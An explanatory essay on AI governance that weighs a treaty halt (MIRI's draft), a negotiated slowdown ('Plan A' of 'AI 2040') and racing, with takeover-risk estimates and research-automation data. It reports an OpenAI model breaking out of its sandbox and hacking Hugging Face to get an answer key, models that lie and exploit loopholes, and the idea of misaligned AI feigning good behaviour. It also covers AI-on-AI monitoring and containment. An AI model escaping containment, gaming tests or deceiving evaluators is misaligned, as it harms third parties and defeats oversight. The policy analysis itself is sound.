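# Restricting frontier AI by international agreement or accelerating alone: costs and benefits

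## What the two strategies are and where AI stands

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the projects that build them. In late 2026 it includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's strongest Claude models. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to handle the next stage of its development, and they often present two strategies to choose from. The first is restriction by international agreement, in which the leading AI powers jointly stop building more capable models or build them only at a pace they set together and can verify. The second is unilateral acceleration, in which one country or company advances as fast as it can without waiting for an agreement and uses the resulting systems for defence, economic growth and AI safety.

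### The basic concepts

Developers build frontier models out of data, algorithms and compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does five times the work of one Nvidia H100 counts as five. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Compute gets so much attention in this debate because it is physical. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that anyone can copy software across a border in seconds, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in buildings large enough to see from space.

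Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In a July 2026 failure, developers wanted an OpenAI model to solve a set of test problems, but it used previously unknown security flaws to break out of its closed environment and then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, in search of the answer key. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI, discusses the incident in an 80,000 Hours interview from the same month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

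Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs are already far better than any grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in physics, military planning and AI research too.

AI research is the field that matters most here because once AI systems do most of the work that improves AI, each generation can help build the next one sooner, and capability may grow very rapidly. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and the loop behind it recursive self-improvement. For example, if an AI finds a training method that is twice as efficient, its developers can use the same chips to train a stronger successor, which then looks for the next method. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. A takeoff of a few months is fast and one of ten years is slow.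 Much of the dispute is about which the world should want and which it can get.

### How far research automation has come

In November 2026 OpenAI reported how well its own agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, do research tasks without human help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Stronger models may not explain the whole rise, since OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

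OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI judged that it had already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that fully improves itself.

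Evidence from outside the company supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports this finding and notes that METR ran no controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. Progress on well-defined tasks may also not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

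None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion, but it does suggest a rough deadline for an agreement. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If either he or OpenAI is about right, governments that want an agreement in place before then have between fifteen months and two years. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, said that the world built arms control agreements piecemeal, over about forty years. The schedule also worries people inside the companies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

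### Why the United States and China matter most

An agreement to restrict frontier AI would need both the United States and China. American companies build the leading models and Chinese developers follow some months behind, so if either country stayed out and kept developing, the other would have little reason to hold back. Kokotajlo's proposal therefore starts with these two and later adds every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Some of those countries would have real leverage. New AI chips come from a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, and a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, as Hamamoto notes.

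The American and Chinese programmes are also less independent than the image of a race suggests. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. One channel is distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, and another is the leakage of algorithms. If he is right, an American sprint should also speed up China. Slowing down or speeding up alone would then change the American lead less than the United States expects.

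### From a full halt to full speed

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the options by the political will each requires and the time it allows for safety work. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which yields about ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. Plan B lacks that cooperation, but the US government cares enough to secure a lead of one to three years and devote it to safety. Plan C relies on a leading company that is two to nine months ahead of its rivals. The company uses those months for alignment work, then hands further research to AI systems it hopes it can trust.

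In Plan D, the company itself is unwilling, but a small team inside it, perhaps ten people, gets limited compute and tries to extract useful safety research from the models while the company continues developing AI. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort and the most useful remaining work is building political will.

Greenblatt also estimated the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, under each plan. His estimates range from 7% under Plan A to about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. By these figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by about 84%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the treaty itself might account for only part of the reduction, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways too.

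This scheme does not include stopping altogether. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, adds that option as Plan S. Greenblatt co-wrote the scenario, which keeps his letters but changes what several of them mean, so people arguing about "Plan B" may have different plans in mind.

| Plan | Greenblatt's scheme of 2025 | *AI 2040* |
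|---|---|---|
| S | Not included | Halt to frontier development |
| A | International cooperation; about ten years | Verified slowdown agreed by the US and China |
| B | US government secures one to three years | US slows down and sabotages Chinese AI |
| C | Leading company spends a lead of two to nine months | US spends a few months of its lead while racing China |
| D | Small team inside an unwilling company | Companies race at nearly full speed |
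| E | Almost no safety effort | Race with under 1% of resources for safety |

Both versions of Plan A let AI keep improving, and both versions of Plan C combine racing with some slowing down, so "agreement or acceleration" describes this range poorly. A government can also move between plans. Kokotajlo points out it could start with negotiations and fall back on B, C or D if they fail. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

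Companies mix the strategies too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it kept its goal for 2028. In August it put tighter security restrictions on its Astra models. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so total use hardly changed. An agreement that restricted some models but let developers shift computing power to others in this way would slow development much less than its signatories expected.

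Four positions cover most of the range. Some people want a treaty to halt AI development (Plan S). Some want a negotiated slowdown, along the lines of Plan A. Others want their country to protect its lead over rivals, and may be willing to use part of that lead for safety, as in Plans B and C. Still others want to accelerate AI to automate safety research, because they expect AI systems to become the best alignment researchers available.

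### The ledger of costs and benefits

The gravest risk is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and humans can no longer correct them or switch them off. Kokotajlo considers this more likely than not if the race continues as it is, partly because the failure may stay hidden. A misaligned system that understands its situation has reason to behave well until it no longer needs to, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the odds of avoiding a takeover in a near-full-speed race at anywhere from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). Slower plans reduce this risk only if researchers use the extra time to make progress on alignment, since ten years without such progress would only postpone the danger.

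Either strategy could lead to war. Racing gives rivals a motive to attack if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Restraint that one side imposes by force also risks war. In the *AI 2040* version of Plan B, cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the American president faces pressure to escalate towards war.

Concentration of power is a danger even if the technology works as its owners wish. Kokotajlo describes a future in which one to three companies take over most of the world's jobs with AI and choose the AI's values in secret. In that future, governments lose much of their reason to care about citizens, because they no longer need their labour. A slowdown gives other companies and countries time to catch up, but it also gives governments new powers over data centres. Some ways of gaining time concentrate power further.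 Plan B in *AI 2040* merges the major American laboratories into a single project that ultimately answers to the president.

But a delay would also forgo benefits. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced intelligence cheaper for people worldwide, help solve alignment and strengthen the defence of critical infrastructure. A halt or slowdown would postpone some of these gains, though how many depends on what remains legal in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still change the world about as much as the internet did, over some twenty years. If he is right, a halt would forgo the benefits that more capable AI would have brought beyond that.

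Finally, a plan's costs and benefits have to be weighed by how likely it is to happen. According to 80,000 Hours, the *AI 2040* team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Hamamoto reports that five of its authors put the chance at 3–15%, and the chance of the race at 25–50%. On Greenblatt's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from his Plan D to his Plan A lowers the overall risk of takeover by only 0.38 points. Someone who can barely affect the odds of a treaty may therefore do more good by improving a worse plan that is more likely to happen. Similarly, Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role, even though Plan A is by far the safest in his scheme.

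## The case for halting frontier AI by treaty

In November 2025 the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence everywhere, including in countries that refuse to join, until researchers know how to build it safely. The team accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and offers the text as an end goal.

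### Why stop, and why for decades

The argument for a halt starts from how developers make AI. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. A model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from them why it made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Nobody can edit the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal, either. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on track to align a superintelligence before they build one. They point to easier problems that companies have not solved: users can still talk models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

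Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave the strongest version of this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. The case for the draft agreement rests on a weaker claim. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since societies already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though most put the chance lower. The failures of current models show that developers lack reliable control today, but not whether better versions of the same methods could provide it. Scher and colleagues do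 not try to prove in full that they couldn't, and someone who rejects that claim has much less reason to accept the rest of the argument.

The case for a long halt rests on uncertainty about how long alignment research will take. Some of the hardest problems may appear only once AI is superintelligent. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a superintelligence took control, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson. Scher and colleagues write that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk or might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades. Leaders could end it early if alignment turned out to be easy, whereas a five-year deal might expire with the problem unsolved. This reasoning shows only that a halt might need to last for decades. Scher and colleagues also expect that, even if alignment were solved quickly, governments would want years to deal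 with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

Waiting to halt development until the danger is closer is risky because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training is no longer enough, because anyone with a copy can run it, and governments would have to police inference as well. Delay also allows chips to spread to more places and gives states time to build secret data centres. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison works only if the downsides of a halt are small relative to the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, so the argument has to account for them.

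A halt would also have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

### What the agreement would require

Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow activities that materially advance towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that ability, any unauthorised development above the agreement's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

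The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI proposal on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same training limits but creates an international agency open to all states. The agency's council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. The November draft leaves most of the checking to the American and Chinese governments. They would hand less authority to an international organisation than under the earlier proposal, but either could block any change, including a relaxation of the limits after researchers had solved alignment.

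The central rules limit the compute used in training as a proxy for capability, which nobody can measure until a model exists. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, and inspectors can check the figure. In the limits below, 10²⁴ means a one followed by 24 zeros, and post-training means further training of a finished model. The times assume 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

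| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Post-training over 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would submit its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The earlier treaty draft allowed a developer to proceed if the agency had not answered within thirty days.

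The largest training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and today's are probably larger. The late-2025 figure is 500 times the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about 1,000 years to complete a run of that size. Finishing in 100 days would take roughly 58,000 H100s, and the run would enter the monitored band after three minutes and pass the ban's threshold in under five hours. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so at the same rate the full run would cost about $500 million.

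The ceiling is also low compared with older and smaller models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted compute. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. MIRI does not think models of this size were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and because it expected algorithms to improve for one or two years before any agreement took effect.

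Better algorithms could quickly undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers would need a little under six years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ run within the 10²⁴ limit. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match existing capabilities might fall by as much as 60-fold a year. If so, developers would need only about eighteen months, and could reach November 2025's frontier capability by mid-2027 while staying under the ceiling chosen that month. The technical body could lower the ceiling, but MIRI acknowledges that smaller runs are harder to detect.

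The draft restricts research as well as compute, because algorithms could keep improving under a limit on compute alone. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions cover training methods that would significantly raise general capability or sharply reduce the compute it takes, training spread across many sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Monitored runs could use only approved methods. Research on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could keep track of it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.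 They dislike restricting research but regard it as unavoidable.

People could keep using AI that existed before the agreement, whatever its size. Governments could not stop people from running the many large models whose weights are already public, but they could prevent major modifications, which is the purpose of the post-training limit. The technical body could also exempt uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above the ceiling.

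Allowing continued use of existing models looks riskier now than in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, since automated researchers could find algorithms that make up for a lack of chips. OpenAI's agents already do part of that research unaided. An agreement signed in 2027 would leave such systems running, so it might need the controls on inference that the draft was meant to avoid. MIRI warned that widespread access to automated researchers would make the research limits harder to verify.

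### Holdouts, stages and an end

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. MIRI expects most states to join, because members could keep chips for permitted uses and because the United States and China could apply strong pressure. Against a state or group that pursued superintelligence, members could use sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. Members that used force would have to limit the harm to others, give their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped.

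The rules for leaving are just as strict. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face action afterwards. These terms go further than the nuclear treaties that MIRI used as models for much of the text. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. That treaty survived those failures, but MIRI thinks a single failure would be intolerable with superintelligence. The proposed agreement could therefore itself lead to war if a nuclear-armed state refused to comply. MIRI answers that states which understood the danger might attack a rival's project even without an agreement, and that inspections and a dispute procedure would give them other options.

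MIRI suggests that governments adopt these measures in stages. The American and Chinese leaders first promise not to begin AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips. They then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. The full agreement begins after they have negotiated limits and tested ways of checking them. Arms control has often developed this way, but the sequence fits poorly with MIRI's own warning against waiting. If AI research is close to full automation, frontier development could pass the point at which MIRI wants to stop while the two governments are still exchanging information.

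The agreement would have no fixed end date. Conditions for lifting the limits might include an alignment field that had been solving problems for years, broad consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

### The costs its authors accept

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would be expensive, but they accept the costs because they consider a race to superintelligence worse. They also discuss each cost individually.

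A halt would forgo the benefits that more capable AI could bring. Supporters of a halt argue that the exemptions would preserve many specialised uses, that existing models would stay available, and that avoiding extinction justifies losing the other benefits. The size of that loss depends on what better general models would have achieved, and MIRI agrees that too low a ceiling would waste a huge amount of value.

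The United States would also surrender its technological lead. American companies could still run their best existing models, so they would mainly lose the chance to extend their advantage. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, Americans included. This argument will not persuade people who believe the leading country could keep its systems under control, and most defenders of a national lead believe something similar.

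Inspections could expose sensitive information, such as training data and the locations of chips. The justification for them is that each government would otherwise assume the other was hiding chips. The November draft tries to limit leaks by supervising and logging inspectors' access and forbidding them to take data away, though they could still learn from what they read. Under the earlier treaty draft, the agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The November draft drops that protection and has the technical body pass the information to both governments.

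AI companies, chipmakers and their investors would lose money. Factories that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or close. The draft would reduce these losses by letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work such as inference. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could compensate owners if it took property to bring chips into monitored sites, and they consider the remaining losses proportionate to the danger.

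The risk of authoritarian abuse may be the cost that troubles democracies most, since the agreement centralises AI infrastructure and has governments track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also say that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse.

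These replies compare the halt with a race. They are much weaker as reasons to prefer it to a negotiated slowdown, which would also need chip tracking and inspections but would forgo fewer benefits. The choice between the two kinds of agreement depends mainly on which would leave the world better prepared.

### The objection that a halt would decay

Some of the sharpest criticism of a halt comes from people who are just as worried about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but does not recommend it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, summarizes its reasons in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026): a halt would be hard to win support for and unstable over time, and its collapse could do great harm.

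Suppose a halt holds for fifteen years and then breaks down. Leaders have changed, memories of the original danger have faded, and some country suspects another of cheating. The race resumes, perhaps with better algorithms developed in secret. If alignment researchers have spent those years with models no stronger than those of 2026, they may know little about the systems that companies are about to build. A slowdown that failed after the same time would at least have given them experience with more capable AI. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this danger, writing that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

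Supporters of a halt reply that useful work would continue during it. In the draft's later stages, governments put resources into alignment research, stronger infrastructure, and ways to handle unemployment and prevent the concentration of power. Researchers could still study existing models, which they understand poorly. Some supporters would also use the time to raise human abilities, for instance through genetics or brain implants, so that more capable people could work on alignment. This proposal is speculative and slow. Children born with genetic advantages would need about twenty years to become researchers, which is one reason its proponents want the halt to last decades.

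Governments could also make a halt harder to reverse by dismantling existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Their draft leaves the chips in place because people could then go on using current AI and governments would accept the terms more readily, but a country that broke the agreement could also resume AI development sooner.

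The reply is strongest on social and political preparation, much of which does not require better AI. It is weaker on alignment, because some experiments need models more capable than today's, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. The research limits could therefore slow the alignment work that the halt is meant to allow time for. Much then depends on whether AI can be capable enough to advance alignment research but still safe to use. Advocates of a slowdown think it probably can. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because early systems that could help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, or impossible to trust.

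Soares takes a position between the two camps. In July 2026, in comments that thezvi quotes, he called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubts it would work as written. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and to press on even when the honest conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S, which in his view "has a shot". He thinks humanity could heed the warnings and stop, given unusual competence and luck.

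A slowdown could also make a later halt easier to carry out, since governments would already know where the chips were and have inspectors in the data centres. But the treaty draft on the book's website advises against smaller steps that only keep a shutdown possible, because its authors are not confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. Soares's route to a halt depends on the evidence arriving in time and on leaders being willing to act on it.

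## The case for a negotiated slowdown that keeps advancing AI

The most detailed proposal for a negotiated slowdown is Plan A, the main storyline of *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project spent about a year writing. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread over more companies and countries. Hamamoto explains that the project recommends that governments carry out the plan, and predicts only what would follow if they did.

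In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan as a story in which America makes only good decisions but every other country follows its own interests, even when that means trying to thwart the United States. The authors chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to write out in detail how they would succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan.

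### The timetable

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028, and without a deal companies would build superintelligence in 2030. In 2029 the president proposes international cooperation and China accepts. Chinese leaders also worry about social disruption and rogue AI, and they fear what the United States might do if it built superintelligence first. Both countries stop all new training runs but keep using existing models while inspectors locate the chips. By the end of the year most of the world has joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

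Training restarts in 2030 under a capability ceiling, which the United States and China raise together, at the same rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still build the models, and people worldwide can use them. The ceiling rises fast at first. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told a critic quoted by thezvi that the plan is to scale quickly to AI as capable as top human experts "and only then pause". The pause begins in 2035 and lasts five years, while researchers work on alignment with a great deal of help from AI. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits. People hand over institutions and equipment to AI until they can no longer shut it all down, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

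In Alexander's account of the 2040 handover, aligned AI systems would get the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader could launch them in a coup, while humans would still decide everyday policy. He admits that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He would wait until 2100 if the trusted systems thought it would take that long to make superintelligence safe.

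The earlier dates are uncertain too. When the project started, Larsen thought there was about an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by 2030. Kokotajlo expects events to move faster than in the scenario. His median date for full automation is before the scenario's deal, so governments might have to negotiate during an intelligence explosion.

### Why a middle speed

The danger of going too fast is loss of control. The proposal relies mainly on containment until 2035, because its authors do not expect anyone to have solved alignment by then. AI systems would work in guarded data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them, and people would investigate anything suspicious. The authors think this could contain an AI about as capable as a top human expert but not a superintelligence, so the proposal places the pause between those two levels.

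Alexander also gives several reasons not to go too slowly, mainly that agreements break down. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These examples show that governments should not count on an agreement lasting fifty years, but they are weak evidence about whether governments can count on eleven. A deal as durable as the START treaties would last well beyond 2040, while one as fragile as the Iran deal would collapse in 2031, when the ceiling was still rising.

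The risk of a covert project is another reason for a slowdown that keeps advancing AI. By one estimate, a country that hid a small share of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to dominate everyone else. The longer the agreement runs past that point, the more likely cheating is to succeed.

Hardware and algorithms also keep improving, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may one day need only a university department's computers. Inspectors could not find every such machine, so governments would have to monitor people much more closely or hold back technology in general. Alexander would rather finish the work before they face that choice.

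He adds that more capable AI might help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters, a consideration left out of the main text. As alignment research makes AI safer, each further year of waiting reduces the danger from AI by less, while the risk of these other disasters adds up. He thinks this would justify a somewhat longer delay than the other reasons do, but still decades rather than centuries.

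Most of these points also count against a long halt. Plan A can restrict research and chip design less than MIRI's draft treaty does because it is meant to end sooner.

### More chips, fewer new algorithms

Under Plan A, most of the improvement in AI comes from more compute rather than better algorithms. Companies build much larger data centres, while regulators limit algorithmic progress and ban the most dangerous lines of research. Plan A calls this principle "reversibility", because governments can switch off a data centre but nobody can take back a leaked algorithm.

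Advancing AI through more compute rather than better algorithms keeps dangerous AI expensive to build and easy to detect. If developers reached a dangerous level of capability by training on 100,000 chips with familiar methods, a country that wanted to copy the result in secret would have to hide about that many chips. If they instead used an algorithm ten times as efficient, anyone who learned the algorithm would need only 10,000.

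It also takes an enormous number of chips. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, roughly 200 times the stock when the deal begins, going by Hamamoto's figures. If the agreement broke down, the chips' owners could quickly turn them to AI research. The researcher Tom Davidson raised this problem, called compute overhang, as an objection to the plan.

Enforcing limits on algorithms would also be hard. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge whether a new training method is a harmless refinement or a dangerous advance. One contributor to the project, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, prefers a variant called Plan A*, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project concedes, in its suggestions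 for further work, that such a plan would be easier to enforce and would answer Davidson's concern. But it would leave fewer chips for medicine and the rest of the economy, and a covert project would benefit from every improvement in algorithms.

### Making research public

Plan A's most unusual feature is what it calls total research transparency, which would require companies to publish nearly all their AI research. Anyone could see what a company's own researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could pay to run the same experiments. Model weights, customer data and some training data would stay secret. According to Alexander, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades.

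Proponents expect publishing AI research to weaken the race between companies. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a dangerous plan. A model that reasons in a form nobody can read might perform better, so each company now has a motive to develop one before its rivals do. If research were public, each company could see that the others were not trying, and would have to share any advantage it gained. Publication would also help companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and make it much harder for a developer to train a model to be secretly loyal to its owner.

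Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports the idea in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She draws on METR's assessment of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which examined the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to tie every question to that risk in advance. It could ask about specific worries but could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, companies could redact whatever they wanted, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the material. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anybody knows of a door that might be unlocked.

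With full transparency, outside researchers could find problems they had not thought to ask about and check directly whether a company was following a rule. But Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. She expects a more limited arrangement, built on outside audits.

METR's experience is good evidence that evaluators need far more access than they have, but weaker evidence that everyone else needs it too. Plan A considers a version in which auditors work alongside researchers at closed sites and release only edited reports. It guesses that about 47% of algorithmic progress would still leak, mostly through what people remember when they leave the site, compared with 67% under full publication. Plan A accepts the extra leakage from full publication because it is more concerned about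 bad regulation than about covert projects, and it expects regulators to make fewer mistakes if anyone can check the evidence.

Some critics reject the idea because of that leakage alone. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. If they published it, controlling the big data centres would no longer help. The reader wanted to allow only people with security clearances to work with advanced AI knowledge, and to make spreading it a serious crime, much as governments do with knowledge of nuclear weapons.

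A member of the team replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit that harm. Another participant objected that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run superintelligent systems without the other finding out, and the deal would probably not survive. The reader agreed that this would still be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

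The plan is more likely to work if people need large amounts of compute to find such an algorithm. One defender of the plan thinks about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on working at scale, in which case controlling the data centres would slow most of it. But one big discovery among the remaining 10% could still undo the plan. The reader also observed that researchers gave away many of the ideas behind modern AI, including the transformer. If so, taking the profit out of secret algorithms will not stop people from looking for new ones.

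### What people would gain

Advocates of a slowdown think that AI at the level of top human experts would bring most of the benefits people hope for, years before anyone builds superintelligence. In the scenario the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with a usual American rate of around 3%. Governments charge fees for compute and for permits to operate robots, and pay most of the money out as a "citizen's dividend". Hamamoto reports these projections, in 2025 dollars:

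| Projection | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI and robots, by value | About 20% | About 85% |
| Yearly dividend for an American adult | $45,000 | About $1 million |
| Average yearly dividend outside the US | $1,200 | $9,000 |

The share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, so most people would come to live on the dividend. The dividend's purchasing power is hard to estimate, because automation makes manufactured goods very cheap while land gets more expensive.

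The scenario also includes cures for various diseases. Alexander suggests that people who hope for a cancer cure by 2050 could have one by 2035. The United States and China confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor, because unequal growth rates could quickly leave one economy much larger than the other. If the two economies started out equal and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years.

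Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy". The authors are confident that AI will transform the economy and let governments make very large payments, but not about the amounts. In July, Alexander gave the dividend as $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, and the figures have since changed a good deal. The most optimistic assumption may be that voters and leaders will adopt a long series of sensible policies, which the authors hope trustworthy AI forecasters will persuade them to do. The scenario is less optimistic about payments to foreigners, which are small as a concession to political reality, though the authors do not think them fair.

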